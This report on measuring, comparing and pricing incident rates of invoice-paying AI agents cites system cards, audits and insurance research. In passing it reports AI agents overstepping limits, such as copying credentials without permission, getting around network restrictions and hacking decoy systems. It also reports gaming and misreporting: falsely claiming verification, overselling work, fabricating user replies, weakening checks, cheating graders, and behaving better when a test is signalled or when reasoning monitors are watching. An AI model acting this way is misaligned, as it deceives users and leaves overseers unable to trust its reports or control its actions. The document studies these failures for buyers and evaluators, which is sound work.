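### Who knows the exposure

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic know how many requests their models answer, but they often can't tell whether an action was authorized, because the rule may be in an approval policy that the customer never gave the model.

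The company that sells the scaffold, like A or B, can count runs and actions for each customer, and it knows which permissions the customer set. If it had access to every customer's supplier records, it could also count payments to the wrong accounts. It would still miss a payment for goods that never arrived unless the customer reported it.

The finance department can count both the incidents and the invoices, because it knows how many invoices came in, what it owed on each and who had to approve it. But it has this information only for its own deployment, not for the same agent at other companies. If finance departments at many companies used the same definition of an incident and pooled their counts, they could calculate a rate that no single buyer or vendor could.

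### Counts from developers' own traffic

Developers have published some incident rates from their employees' use of agents. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, a rate similar to Mythos 5's. Anthropic later reported that the rate for Mythos 5.1 was also below 0.01%. A completion is usually one reply from the model, and an agent may need dozens to finish a task.

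A ceiling of 0.01% sounds reassuring, but in 100 million completions, a rate just below it would mean nearly 10,000 incidents.

The most detailed severity figures come from OpenAI's simulated replay of internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 34 severe flags, compared with low-severity flags, such as those for overstated confidence, on about 7,400 tasks (13.62%). Sol had low-severity flags on 19.46% of tasks, so Astra's rate was only 30% lower. The size of Astra's advantage therefore depends on which severity levels a buyer counts. All flags so far at OpenAI's highest severity level, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, have been false alarms or have come from artificial tests.

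Outsiders can also count incidents when users share their sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research organization Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset and some from Transluce's own work. An AI judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions, meaning the agent seriously misled the user about how complete or well tested its work was. In one session, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to the agent's questions for the user. The agent made up replies and saved them as the user's decisions.

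The published rates use at least four different exposure units:

| Source | Event | Rate per 10,000 | Exposure unit | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Getting around restrictions or seeking illegitimate access | Below 1 | Completions | Live |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Harassment in a reply | 0.86 | Conversation turns | Simulated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Severe misbehavior | 6.3 | Coding tasks | Simulated |
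| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe overselling | 180 | Coding sessions | Live |

The incident rates for Opus 5 and Astra are not directly comparable because they use different units and the two companies count different events. Astra's number is at least six times as high as Opus 5's. But if a coding task took 20 completions, a rate of 1 per 10,000 completions could mean up to 20 affected tasks per 10,000, which is three times Astra's rate.

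Even one developer's figures are hard to compare over time. The highest rate in OpenAI's chart for GPT-5.6 was about a quarter of a percent of employees' coding tasks, or 25 per 10,000, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In the later replay, GPT-5.6 Sol had 13.5 severe flags per 10,000 across all categories. The lower figure doesn't show that Sol improved, because the tasks may have differed, the earlier figure may include milder cases, and OpenAI had increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11.

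Transluce's data also shows how much a few users can affect a rate. Besides overselling, the study counted sessions in which agents skipped or weakened a required check on their work, and found severe cases in 1.9% of sessions. Almost half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user had written unusually detailed review rules. Without that user, the rate would be about 1%, unless the same person also supplied a large share of the sessions. Many other sessions required no check, so agents had nothing to skip. The models also did different work for different users, so Transluce warns against comparing them. A finance department that compared A's rate at a bank with B's rate at a hardware store would have the same problem.

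### Auditing a random sample of payments

The department can avoid most of these problems by auditing its own agent. As in the tests described earlier, it should start with a program that checks every payment order, not just a sample, against the department's records. A person then has to check whether the goods arrived and whether a supplier billed the same delivery under two invoice numbers, because the program can't determine either.

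A clerk can do this for a sample of completed payments. The sample must be random, because choosing payments that suppliers complained about or that looked odd would make the rate too high. Orders that the bank blocked also count, so the department should add them from the bank's records.

The table shows what a month's audit would find if people could detect unauthorized payments only by hand and always recognized one when they saw it. The last column gives the highest rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding none.

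| Payments checked | Chance of finding any of A's 10 | Chance of finding any of B's 25 | Highest plausible rate if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 22% | 60 per 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 65% | 93% | 5.7 per 10,000 |
| 13,000 | 95% | over 99% | 2.0 per 10,000 |

With 5,000 checks, the audit has a 90% chance of missing any given unauthorized payment, so the probability that it misses all ten of A's is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The bounds in the last column are close to those from the rule of three, but slightly lower for the larger samples because those samples cover a sizable part of the month's payments.

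Measuring how often unauthorized payments occur is harder than finding one. If the department checks 5,000 payments a month for a year, or 60,000 in total, it can expect to find about 12 unauthorized payments by A's agent or 30 by B's. Finding 12 would put the rate between 1.0 and 3.5 per 10,000, and finding 30 would put it between 3.4 and 7.1. At three minutes per payment, the audit would take 250 hours a month, more than one clerk's full-time work. If the vendor changed the model during the year, the audit would also combine results from several deployments. Twenty companies that each checked 3,000 payments could reach 60,000 in one month, before the next change, but they would learn only the average rate across their deployments.

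The department could find more unauthorized payments, and recover more money, by concentrating its checks on risky payments. In the earlier example, A's agent makes 21 unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices from new suppliers and 1 per 10,000 from known ones, and new suppliers send 5% of invoices. If the department checked all 2,500 payments to new suppliers and a random 2,500 of the 47,500 to known ones, it would expect to find 5.5 unauthorized payments, compared with 1 in a purely random sample of 5,000.

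However, its estimate of the overall rate would hardly improve. Because the department checked only one in 19 payments to known suppliers, each unauthorized one it found counts as 19 in the estimate. If the true monthly total is 10, the typical error in the estimated total is about 9 payments with either method. A targeted audit helps catch mistakes, but the department still needs to check many ordinary payments to measure the rate.

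A random audit can also show how many incidents the department normally misses. Suppose staff had already noticed 6 of the 12 unauthorized payments the audit found over the year. Ordinary reports would then catch about half of incidents, so 60 entries in the incident log would imply a true total of about 120. This correction is rough, because with only 12 cases the share that staff notice could be anywhere from 21% to 79%, but it is still better than treating the log as complete.

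### What driverless cars offer as a model

Driverless cars have a public rate of the kind that buyers of agents want, crashes per million miles. Measuring it took a great deal of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many test miles would show that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars.

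Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release. Companies have instead collected most of their evidence after release, and more of it on injuries than on deaths, because injuries are common enough to count. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless taxis and 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 80%. The reduction was 55% for crashes reported to the police, so the result depends on which event is counted, as it does with invoices.

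A 2025 follow-up by the same group covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. At the national average, human driving would have led to about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so the study provides little evidence about deaths alone. Most of the researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but both studies passed peer review and anyone can look up the crash reports.

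Incident rates are much easier to measure for invoices than for driving. To show that the agent makes fewer than 2 unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices, the department needs 15,000 invoices without one, the equivalent of 275 million miles without a death. It handles 15,000 invoices in nine days. Rare disasters, however, are as hard to measure as road deaths. To show that the agent sends $500,000 to a stranger less than once in 10 million invoices, the department would need 30 million invoices without such a transfer, which would take 50 years.

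#### Common units

Incidents can be counted per mile for every car company, and they could be counted per invoice for agents that pay suppliers. No single unit works for all agents, because a coding task may take five minutes or two days. Separate rates for invoices, refunds and code changes would be more useful than one rate for all agent work.

#### Mandatory reporting

US regulators have required companies to report crashes of driverless cars since 2021, so a company can't improve its record by not reporting them. But the crash reports don't include total mileage, and comparing crash rates became possible because Waymo also published its miles. A reporting rule for AI agents that covered only incidents would produce a better catalog of incidents, but it wouldn't provide enough information to calculate a rate.

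Reporting also works better for crashes because they are hard to miss. A serious crash leaves damage, witnesses and often an insurance claim, while an agent's duplicate payment can go unnoticed for months. Even so, by official estimates, people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and the Waymo studies raised human drivers' injury-crash rate to allow for this. An agent vendor's count would need a similar correction, which is one reason for buyers to audit random samples.

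#### Matched conditions

The researchers compared Waymo with people driving in the same cities and on similar roads, since a national average would include rural highways where Waymo didn't operate. A fair comparison of agents likewise needs the same mix of known and new suppliers, the same payment rules and the same permissions. The department would also want to compare the agents with its own clerks, whose incident rate it could measure by auditing last year's payments in the same way.

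The department can make a better comparison than the car researchers because it can assign each incoming invoice to A or B at random, while they can't randomly decide whether Waymo or a person makes each trip. Both agents then receive the same mix of invoices on average, and the same clerks check both. Telling rates of 2 and 5 per 10,000 apart requires 61,000 invoices per agent, as calculated earlier. Reaching that number would take about two and a half months, and someone would have to check every payment.

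## What vendors disclose and what a comparable disclosure needs

Until the finance department has an agent to audit, it depends on what vendors publish, and most publish very little about the agent itself. The AI Agent Index surveyed 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had a system card for the agent rather than just for the model inside it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no outside test data for 23.

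The four exceptions were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that build their own models. Apart from the Chinese agents, nearly all the others run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, told the University of Cambridge that many developers focus on the underlying model and disclose little about the agents built on top. For enterprise agents, the kind the department wants, 63% of the safety information the survey looked for was missing, compared with 15% of the information across all topics and agents.

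### Buying without asking

The closest event to an unauthorized payment in system cards is a purchase that the agent makes without asking the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent that browses the web and acts for its user. The agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of consequential actions, a figure OpenAI considers too low because its test wrongly failed many runs. The agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

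The 99.9% figure implies at least 667 cases, because one failure in a smaller test would have given 99.8% or less. If OpenAI also tested 667 transactions and found no missed confirmations, the true rate could still be as high as 45 per 10,000, nine times vendor B's overall rate of unauthorized payments.

In the same card, OpenAI reports that the agent refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, and counts the other 11% as failures. The department should count the refusals as failures instead, because its agent has to transfer money to pay suppliers.

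A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol asked for confirmation before 98% of financial transactions, compared with 100% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Both figures are rounded to the nearest percent, so Sol failed to ask before 150 to 250 of every 10,000 transactions, and GPT-5.5 before up to 50. If A's 2 and B's 5 unauthorized payments per 10,000 were all missed confirmations, both agents would score 100% after the same rounding.

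OpenAI says Sol overstepped at low absolute rates as a coding agent, though more often than GPT-5.5. In one case, a job couldn't read its files, so Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. In another, it wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation when it hadn't. OpenAI noticed that such behavior can be more pronounced when the system prompt emphasizes persistence, so a vendor that tells its agent to clear every invoice by Friday might raise its incident rate.

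The GPT-6 Astra card has a figure for unauthorized transactions themselves. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and sales software. It made the tasks deliberately tricky, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but always left a safe way to finish. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user. Customers get this policy by default.

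| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Sol's rate is 5.6 times Astra's without the policy and 1.7 times Astra's with it. With the policy, Terra does almost as well as Astra. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs behind these percentages, so a buyer can't tell whether 4.3% and 4.6% really differ. The second column is the relevant one for a department with written approval rules.

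### Which published figures match

Sol has two published figures for nearly the same event. It failed to ask for confirmation before 2% of transactions in one card and made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 7.4% in the next. Both tests had a confirmation policy, but the second was harder and may have counted errors other than missed confirmations. The choice of test changed the figure by a factor of nearly four, even for one model from one developer.

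Two figures are comparable if they measure the same event, use the same exposure unit and come from the same scaffold. In these cards, only figures from the same test meet those conditions. These include the figures for the four models in the table above and those for Sol and Astra in OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, although Sol and Astra ran with different system prompts.

Comparing figures from different cards can be misleading even when the figures have the same name. The rate of severity level 3 misbehavior was 0.01% in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and 0.135% for Sol in the Astra card. Between the two cards, OpenAI cautioned that its severity levels were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, and it later added more categories of misbehavior. The thirteenfold difference may therefore not reflect a real increase from one model to the next.

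Figures from different developers aren't comparable either. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* cites Anthropic's figure of 0.3% for destructive actions by the final version of the model. OpenAI's figure for Astra is 0.0%, but it comes from the simulated workplaces, while Anthropic's covers destructive actions in production. Google's one agent-specific card in the AI Agent Index is for a Gemini 2.5 model, so it is of little use to a buyer whose vendor uses Gemini 4.

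### Three state laws

Three US states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

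None of the three laws requires an incident rate. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers to escape control in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ten unauthorized payments a month would be far below that threshold. From 2027, California will publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, but developers don't have to report how much work their models did, so the summary will lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

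AI companies' safety frameworks are no substitute for comparable incident rates. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks mostly concern thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that even the updated frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

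The laws also apply only to companies that develop frontier models, so A has nothing to report if it just puts another company's model in its own scaffold. The Illinois audits could still help buyers by creating a group of auditors who know how to check an AI company's records.

### A minimum disclosure

No law requires vendors to disclose an incident rate, so the department has to ask for one, along with enough detail to compare it with others. The table lists the minimum a vendor should disclose, with invented details for A.

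| Item | Vendor A's entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A payment order submitted to the bank with a wrong payee, wrong amount, missing approval or exceeded limit. Each order counts once, including orders the bank blocked. |
| Exposure unit | Invoices received, including those the agent returned to a clerk |
| Count and exposure | 12 in 60,000, or 2 per 10,000 (7 wrong payees, 3 exceeded limits, 2 missing approvals) |
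| 95% confidence interval | 1.0 to 3.5 per 10,000 |
| Judge error | A program flagged 31 orders, and people confirmed 12. It caught all 200 unauthorized payments that A had planted to test it. |
| Model version | Model P, version 4.1, at its highest reasoning setting |
| Scaffold and permissions | A's scaffold, version 7.2. The agent can pay invoices of up to $20,000 without approval and can't read other agents' logs. |
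| Task mix | Recorded invoices from three customers: 57,000 from known suppliers (6 incidents) and 3,000 from new ones (6 incidents) |
| Safeguards | Supplier lookup and the model developer's filters on, no review by a clerk |
| Date | Invoices from September and October 2026, tested in November |
| Tester | A's own staff, using a simulated bank. Nobody outside A has checked the logs. |

The department should first check that B uses the same event and exposure unit, and that A's entries for the model, scaffold, permissions and safeguards match the product A is offering.

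With the task mix, the department can recalculate the rate for its own work. If new suppliers send 30% of its invoices, as in the earlier example, the expected rate is about 6.7 per 10,000. This estimate is much less certain than A's headline rate because it depends mostly on six incidents in 3,000 invoices. The true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 14. Before rejecting A in favor of B's steady rate of 5, the department could ask A to test more invoices from new suppliers.

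The table contains no customer names or invoices, so publishing it would not expose A's confidential customer data. A could show the more sensitive details of its safeguards only to serious buyers, to avoid helping attackers. Cost is a better objection to disclosure, because a test of 60,000 invoices is expensive for a small vendor. Such a vendor might reasonably publish a smaller test with a wider interval, which would still be useful because the buyer could see how little the test had ruled out.

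OpenAI already comes close to this standard in its reporting on Astra's internal coding work. It defines the event, reports 34 severe flags in 54,218 tasks, and names the model, the scaffold and the source of the tasks. Readers can use these counts to calculate a 95% confidence interval of about 4.3 to 8.8 severe flags per 10,000 tasks.

Buyers can't work out the judge's error from those figures. OpenAI identified misbehavior by having its judge read the model's written reasoning, and it also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehavior than earlier models' did. Suppose the judge's 73 flags for Sol were 90% of the severe cases, and its 34 flags for Astra were only 50%. The true totals would then be about 81 and 68, so Astra would have 16% fewer cases than Sol rather than 53% fewer. After testing Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more worried if a later model's observed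 misbehavior fell sharply, since the model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognize many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning, so the judge probably missed fewer of those.

The date matters because cards change after publication. OpenAI edited the Astra card on three days in its first month, once to correct health scores after finding a misconfigured test. It also updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. The Astra card was less than three months old when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed OpenAI's next flagship card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

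### Gaming the rate

A vendor can publish a misleading rate without inventing any numbers, most easily by counting a narrower type of event. In the four-scenario test described earlier, B's agent made 5 unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices, of which 0.2 went to a wrong account. A's agent made 1.2 payments to a wrong account per 10,000 invoices. If both vendors published only payments to wrong accounts, B would look six times as safe as A, although its agent makes two and a half times as many unauthorized payments overall. Buyers can easily spot this when vendors disclose counts for each type of fault, as A does.

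A vendor can also test several configurations and report only the best result. Suppose B writes ten equally safe versions of its agent's instructions and tests each on 85 risky invoices. At B's true rate of 28%, each version should make about 24 unauthorized payments, but the version with the fewest will typically make about 17, or 20%, by chance. B could then advertise 3.6 unauthorized payments per 10,000 invoices instead of 5. The department should ask how many versions the vendor tried and whether it retested the chosen one on new invoices, which would remove most of this advantage.

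Comparisons with an older product can similarly overstate improvement when the test is built around the older product's failures. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 risky invoices. It fails on about 100, and the vendor makes those 100 into a test. The same agent would fail on only about 10 of them the next time, so its failure rate would seem to fall from 100% to 10% even though the agent hadn't changed. In one test of resistance to misuse, OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, and it explains that this lowers those models' scores.

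Training on the test is harder to detect. The Astra card includes a hacking test with decoy systems that the model was not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI wrote this test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Astra improved much less on ordinary unauthorized transactions, from 7.4% to 4.3% with the confirmation policy. A skeptic might conclude that OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to avoid the widely known hacking failure.

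OpenAI says it built no training tasks to target the decoy test, though it did penalize cheating in general. It also created two other tests after Astra's training finished. In one, models ran into a barrier such as a denied request for access. Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. This is better evidence of a real improvement, because Astra could not have trained on the test.

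Evaluation awareness can also lower an incident rate, even if the developer never intended it to. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in one coding environment with a planted shortcut. Adding a line that told the model it was taking part in a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

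On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task with no planted shortcut, and peralice tentatively concluded that it takes advantage of weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and the 34% and 7% come from a single environment. Even so, buyers should be wary of a low rate from a test with obvious traps.

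### Private tests and paid testers

Private test items, such as Gray Swan's, are harder to train on, but buyers can't check whether the scenarios resemble their own work. The items also aren't fully private, since anyone testing a closed model has to send them to the developer's servers. And a model can recognize that a scenario is a test even if it has never seen it. A tester could publish a few retired scenarios each year to show buyers what kind of work the incident rate covers.

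An outside tester can prevent the other two kinds of gaming by fixing the event and the configuration in advance, provided it doesn't depend too much on the companies it tests. Gray Swan has an independence policy for its tracker, but it also sells private evaluations to model developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" and a steady supply of attacks for improving their training and safeguards. Gray Swan therefore earns money by helping developers fix the kinds of weakness on which it publicly ranks them.

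OpenAI, whose models lead the tracker's cheating results, published Gray Swan's tests of Astra in its system card. Over 15 attempts per scenario, attackers using hidden instructions had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Gray Swan among the outside organizations that have tested models before release.

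There is no sign that Gray Swan has favored a customer. It promises to publish every result, so it can't quietly drop a bad one, and buyers would stop trusting a biased ranking. But buyers could trust the tracker more easily if they knew how much each ranked company pays Gray Swan.

Transluce, the nonprofit that studied real coding sessions, makes a similar disclosure in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It reports that donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue and donations from OpenAI employees 6%. It also reports that it received nothing from AI developers themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. The 32% is a large share, but disclosing it lets readers take it into account.

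Some evaluators want stricter rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators who work inside AI companies have no other significant business with those companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Gray Swan's sales to developers would raise the same question about other business, although its tracker isn't an embedded evaluation.

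Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's standard is too weak because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The paper also argues that the standard can't stop testers from softening a report for fear of losing future access. This concern is weaker for testers who use ordinary paid access to released models, as a buyer can, than for those who need access before release.

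Developers also influence the terms of outside assessments. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That protects customers, but the published rate can then apply to a version that nobody uses anymore, so the tester should report the rate both before and after the fix. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better.

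Pooled funding would suit invoice agents well. Vendors could pay into a common fund, and a group of buyers could choose the tester. An auditor could also check a vendor's own count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims using secure access to private information. For A, an auditor could confirm from the logs that there were 12 unauthorized payments in 60,000 invoices while keeping customers' invoices confidential. Customers could also check a forecast against their own payments. This method is the hardest to game, but it gives a result only after somebody has bought the product.

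### Composite scores

If a vendor publishes no rate, the department may find a risk score instead. The AI Risk Quadrant, from the security company Adversa AI, rates agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them (attack surface, 1 to 10), how much damage a compromised agent could do (blast radius, 1 to 10), and how good their protections are (defenses, 0 to 15). It combines the three as

score = blast radius × (attack surface × defenses / 7 + 5) / (attack surface + 5).

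Higher scores are better. The score measures how much capability a company can reasonably adopt given the agent's protections, not how often the agent misbehaves, and the results look odd if a buyer confuses the two. When defenses are rated 7, the score equals the blast radius, so an agent with a blast radius of 4 scores 4, which Adversa AI labels medium risk. If the vendor gives the agent much wider access and its blast radius rises to 8, the score also rises to 8 and the label improves to minimal risk.

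Evidence of a security flaw can also raise an agent's score. Adversa AI raises an agent's attack surface rating when researchers publish a serious flaw, and if the agent's defenses are rated above 7, a higher attack surface rating means a higher score. For example, a serious flaw in how an agent runs tools could raise its attack surface rating from 5 to 5.6. If its blast radius is rated 6 and its defenses 10, its score would rise from 7.29 to 7.36, unless Adversa AI also lowered the defense rating because of the flaw.

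The ratings behind the score are more useful than the score. Adversa AI publishes its method, gives vendors limited credit for protections that outsiders can't verify, and asks whether an agent can make purchases without approval. The department could use those ratings to decide which permissions to remove before a trial. But Adversa AI rates each agent's default settings, so the score wouldn't change if the department lowered the payment limit from $20,000 to $500.

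## Using a rate to choose, price and insure an agent

Once the finance department has comparable incident rates for A and B, it can turn them into money:

expected loss = exposure × rate × average loss × share not caught in time.

Suppose an unauthorized payment costs $400 on average: $300 to find and recover it, as before, and $100 in money never recovered. At 50,000 invoices a month, with none caught in time, A's expected loss is 50,000 × 0.0002 × $400 × 1 = $4,000 a month and B's is 50,000 × 0.0005 × $400 × 1 = $10,000. The $6,000 difference is 12 cents per invoice. If A charges 10 cents more per invoice than B, A is cheaper overall by $1,000 a month, but if it charges 15 cents more, B is cheaper by $1,500.

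The last two factors can change the result. If the bank's fraud filter stops 70% of both agents' unauthorized payments before they cost anything, the gap shrinks to $1,800, and A is no longer worth an extra 10 cents.

The average loss may also differ between vendors. In the earlier comparison of exposure units, A's unauthorized payments averaged $20,000 and B's $1,000. If 1% of that money is never recovered, A's agent costs $5,000 a month and B's $7,750, including the $300 per payment for recovery. If 5% is never recovered, A's costs $13,000 and B's $8,750. A's agent costs less only when the unrecovered share is below about 2.6%, so the department needs to know how much money it usually recovers.

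### When the choice stops being clear

Each rate could easily be wrong by a factor of three if it comes from a small test or a rough forecast. The table uses the $400 average again to show how much an error that large matters.

| True rates | A's monthly loss | B's monthly loss | Saving from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | $4,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Both a third as high | $1,333 | $3,333 | $2,000 |
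| Both three times as high | $12,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
| A three times as high, B a third | $12,000 | $3,333 | −$8,667 |
| A a third as high, B three times | $1,333 | $30,000 | $28,667 |

If one flaw in the test distorts both rates equally, A is still the safer agent, but the department can't tell whether A is worth an extra $5,000 a month. Suppose instead that the errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, and that each rate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth. A then has about an 88% chance of being safer, but only about a 55% chance of being cheaper overall if it costs $5,000 more a month.

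More testing might settle the question, but it could cost more than it saves. When the price difference nearly cancels the difference in expected losses, the department could reasonably choose on other grounds, such as how much damage each agent could do in a single mistake.

### Large losses and shared losses

A single $500,000 transfer to a stranger would cost as much as 125 months of A's ordinary errors and cancel nearly seven years of savings from choosing A over B. If such a transfer happens once in 10 million invoices, it adds $2,500 a month to the expected loss. At once in a million, it adds $25,000 a month, far more than either agent's ordinary errors cost.

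Even a correct expected loss doesn't tell the department how bad a bad month could be. Insurers usually charge extra for that risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose this premium for AI agents:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases,

where θ and λ are markups. At one transfer per 10 million invoices, the department has a 0.5% chance of losing $500,000 in any month. The expected loss is $2,500, but the average over the worst 5% of months is $50,000. With θ = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the premium for this risk alone is $3,000 + $2,500 = $5,500, more than twice the expected loss.

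Xu and colleagues argue that insurers should base prices on each customer's tasks and the agent's recorded actions, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a financial workflow. In a simulated portfolio, charging every customer of a product the same price gave an average pricing error of about $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for their method. Under the flat price, customers with financial deployments underpaid by up to $55,000 per task, and customers with little at stake covered the difference. The researchers wrote the rules that generated the losses, so real claims could differ considerably. Their general point is still plausible, because a mistake costs more when the agent can move money.

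Insurers also worry about many customers having the same failure at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that approves a whole production run of defective goods, which leads to thousands of identical claims. Insurers normally reduce their risk by covering many customers, but that works only if the customers' losses are largely independent. For shared failures, Xu and colleagues show that the variance of the average loss per customer never falls below

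q(1 − q)(S − I)²,

where q is the chance of a shared failure, S is the average loss per customer when one happens, and I is the average loss otherwise.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 departments like this one, all using A's agent. With independent errors costing $400 each, the average monthly loss per department would typically vary by only about $13. A 1% monthly chance that a faulty model update costs every department $100,000 would raise that variation to about $9,600, and signing up more customers would not reduce it.

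*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so such failures could spread widely. It also reports that most developers keep a backup model from another company. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but if the model is paying the wrong accounts, the vendor has to notice before it can switch. Customers would also find it harder to collect compensation from A after a shared failure, because they would all be claiming at once.

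### A lower rate or a tighter control

The department can reduce its losses by choosing a safer agent or by limiting what the agent may do. In TechTarget's *AI agent security*, Randall Hunt of the consultancy Caylent suggests starting agents with read-only access and then adding narrow permissions, with transaction limits and human approval. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance warns there that "instruction is not containment." The department's payment system should therefore enforce the limit, since the agent might ignore one that appears only in its prompt.

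Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to review a payment, at a cost of $2, and catches 80% of the unauthorized ones. Reviewing all 50,000 invoices would cost $100,000 a month, ten times B's expected loss. Xu and colleagues' rule is to intervene only when the expected saving is at least as large as the cost. Under that rule, an invoice should be reviewed only if the chance of an unauthorized payment is at least 1 in 160, or 62.5 per 10,000. Even A's invoices from new suppliers, at 21 per 10,000, are below that threshold.

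The risky invoices from the earlier four-scenario test easily qualify. The department receives about 90 of them a month, and both agents made unauthorized payments only on these invoices. A program could find them by comparing each invoice with the department's records.

| Review by a clerk | A: losses plus review | B: losses plus review | Saving from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
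| The 90 risky invoices | $980 | $2,180 | $1,200 |
| Every invoice | $100,800 | $102,000 | $1,200 |

B's agent with the targeted review costs less than A's agent without it. The review also cuts the value of A's lower rate from $6,000 a month to $1,200, so the department should choose its controls before deciding how much extra to pay for a safer agent.

This depends on the clerk paying attention. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*, Snape (2026) reports the insurance broker Lockton's warning that human safeguards are becoming less effective. If the clerk caught only 20% of the unauthorized payments, A's cost would be $3,380 and B's $8,180, and the lower rate would regain most of its value. The department could measure the clerk's catch rate by adding a few known errors to the queue.

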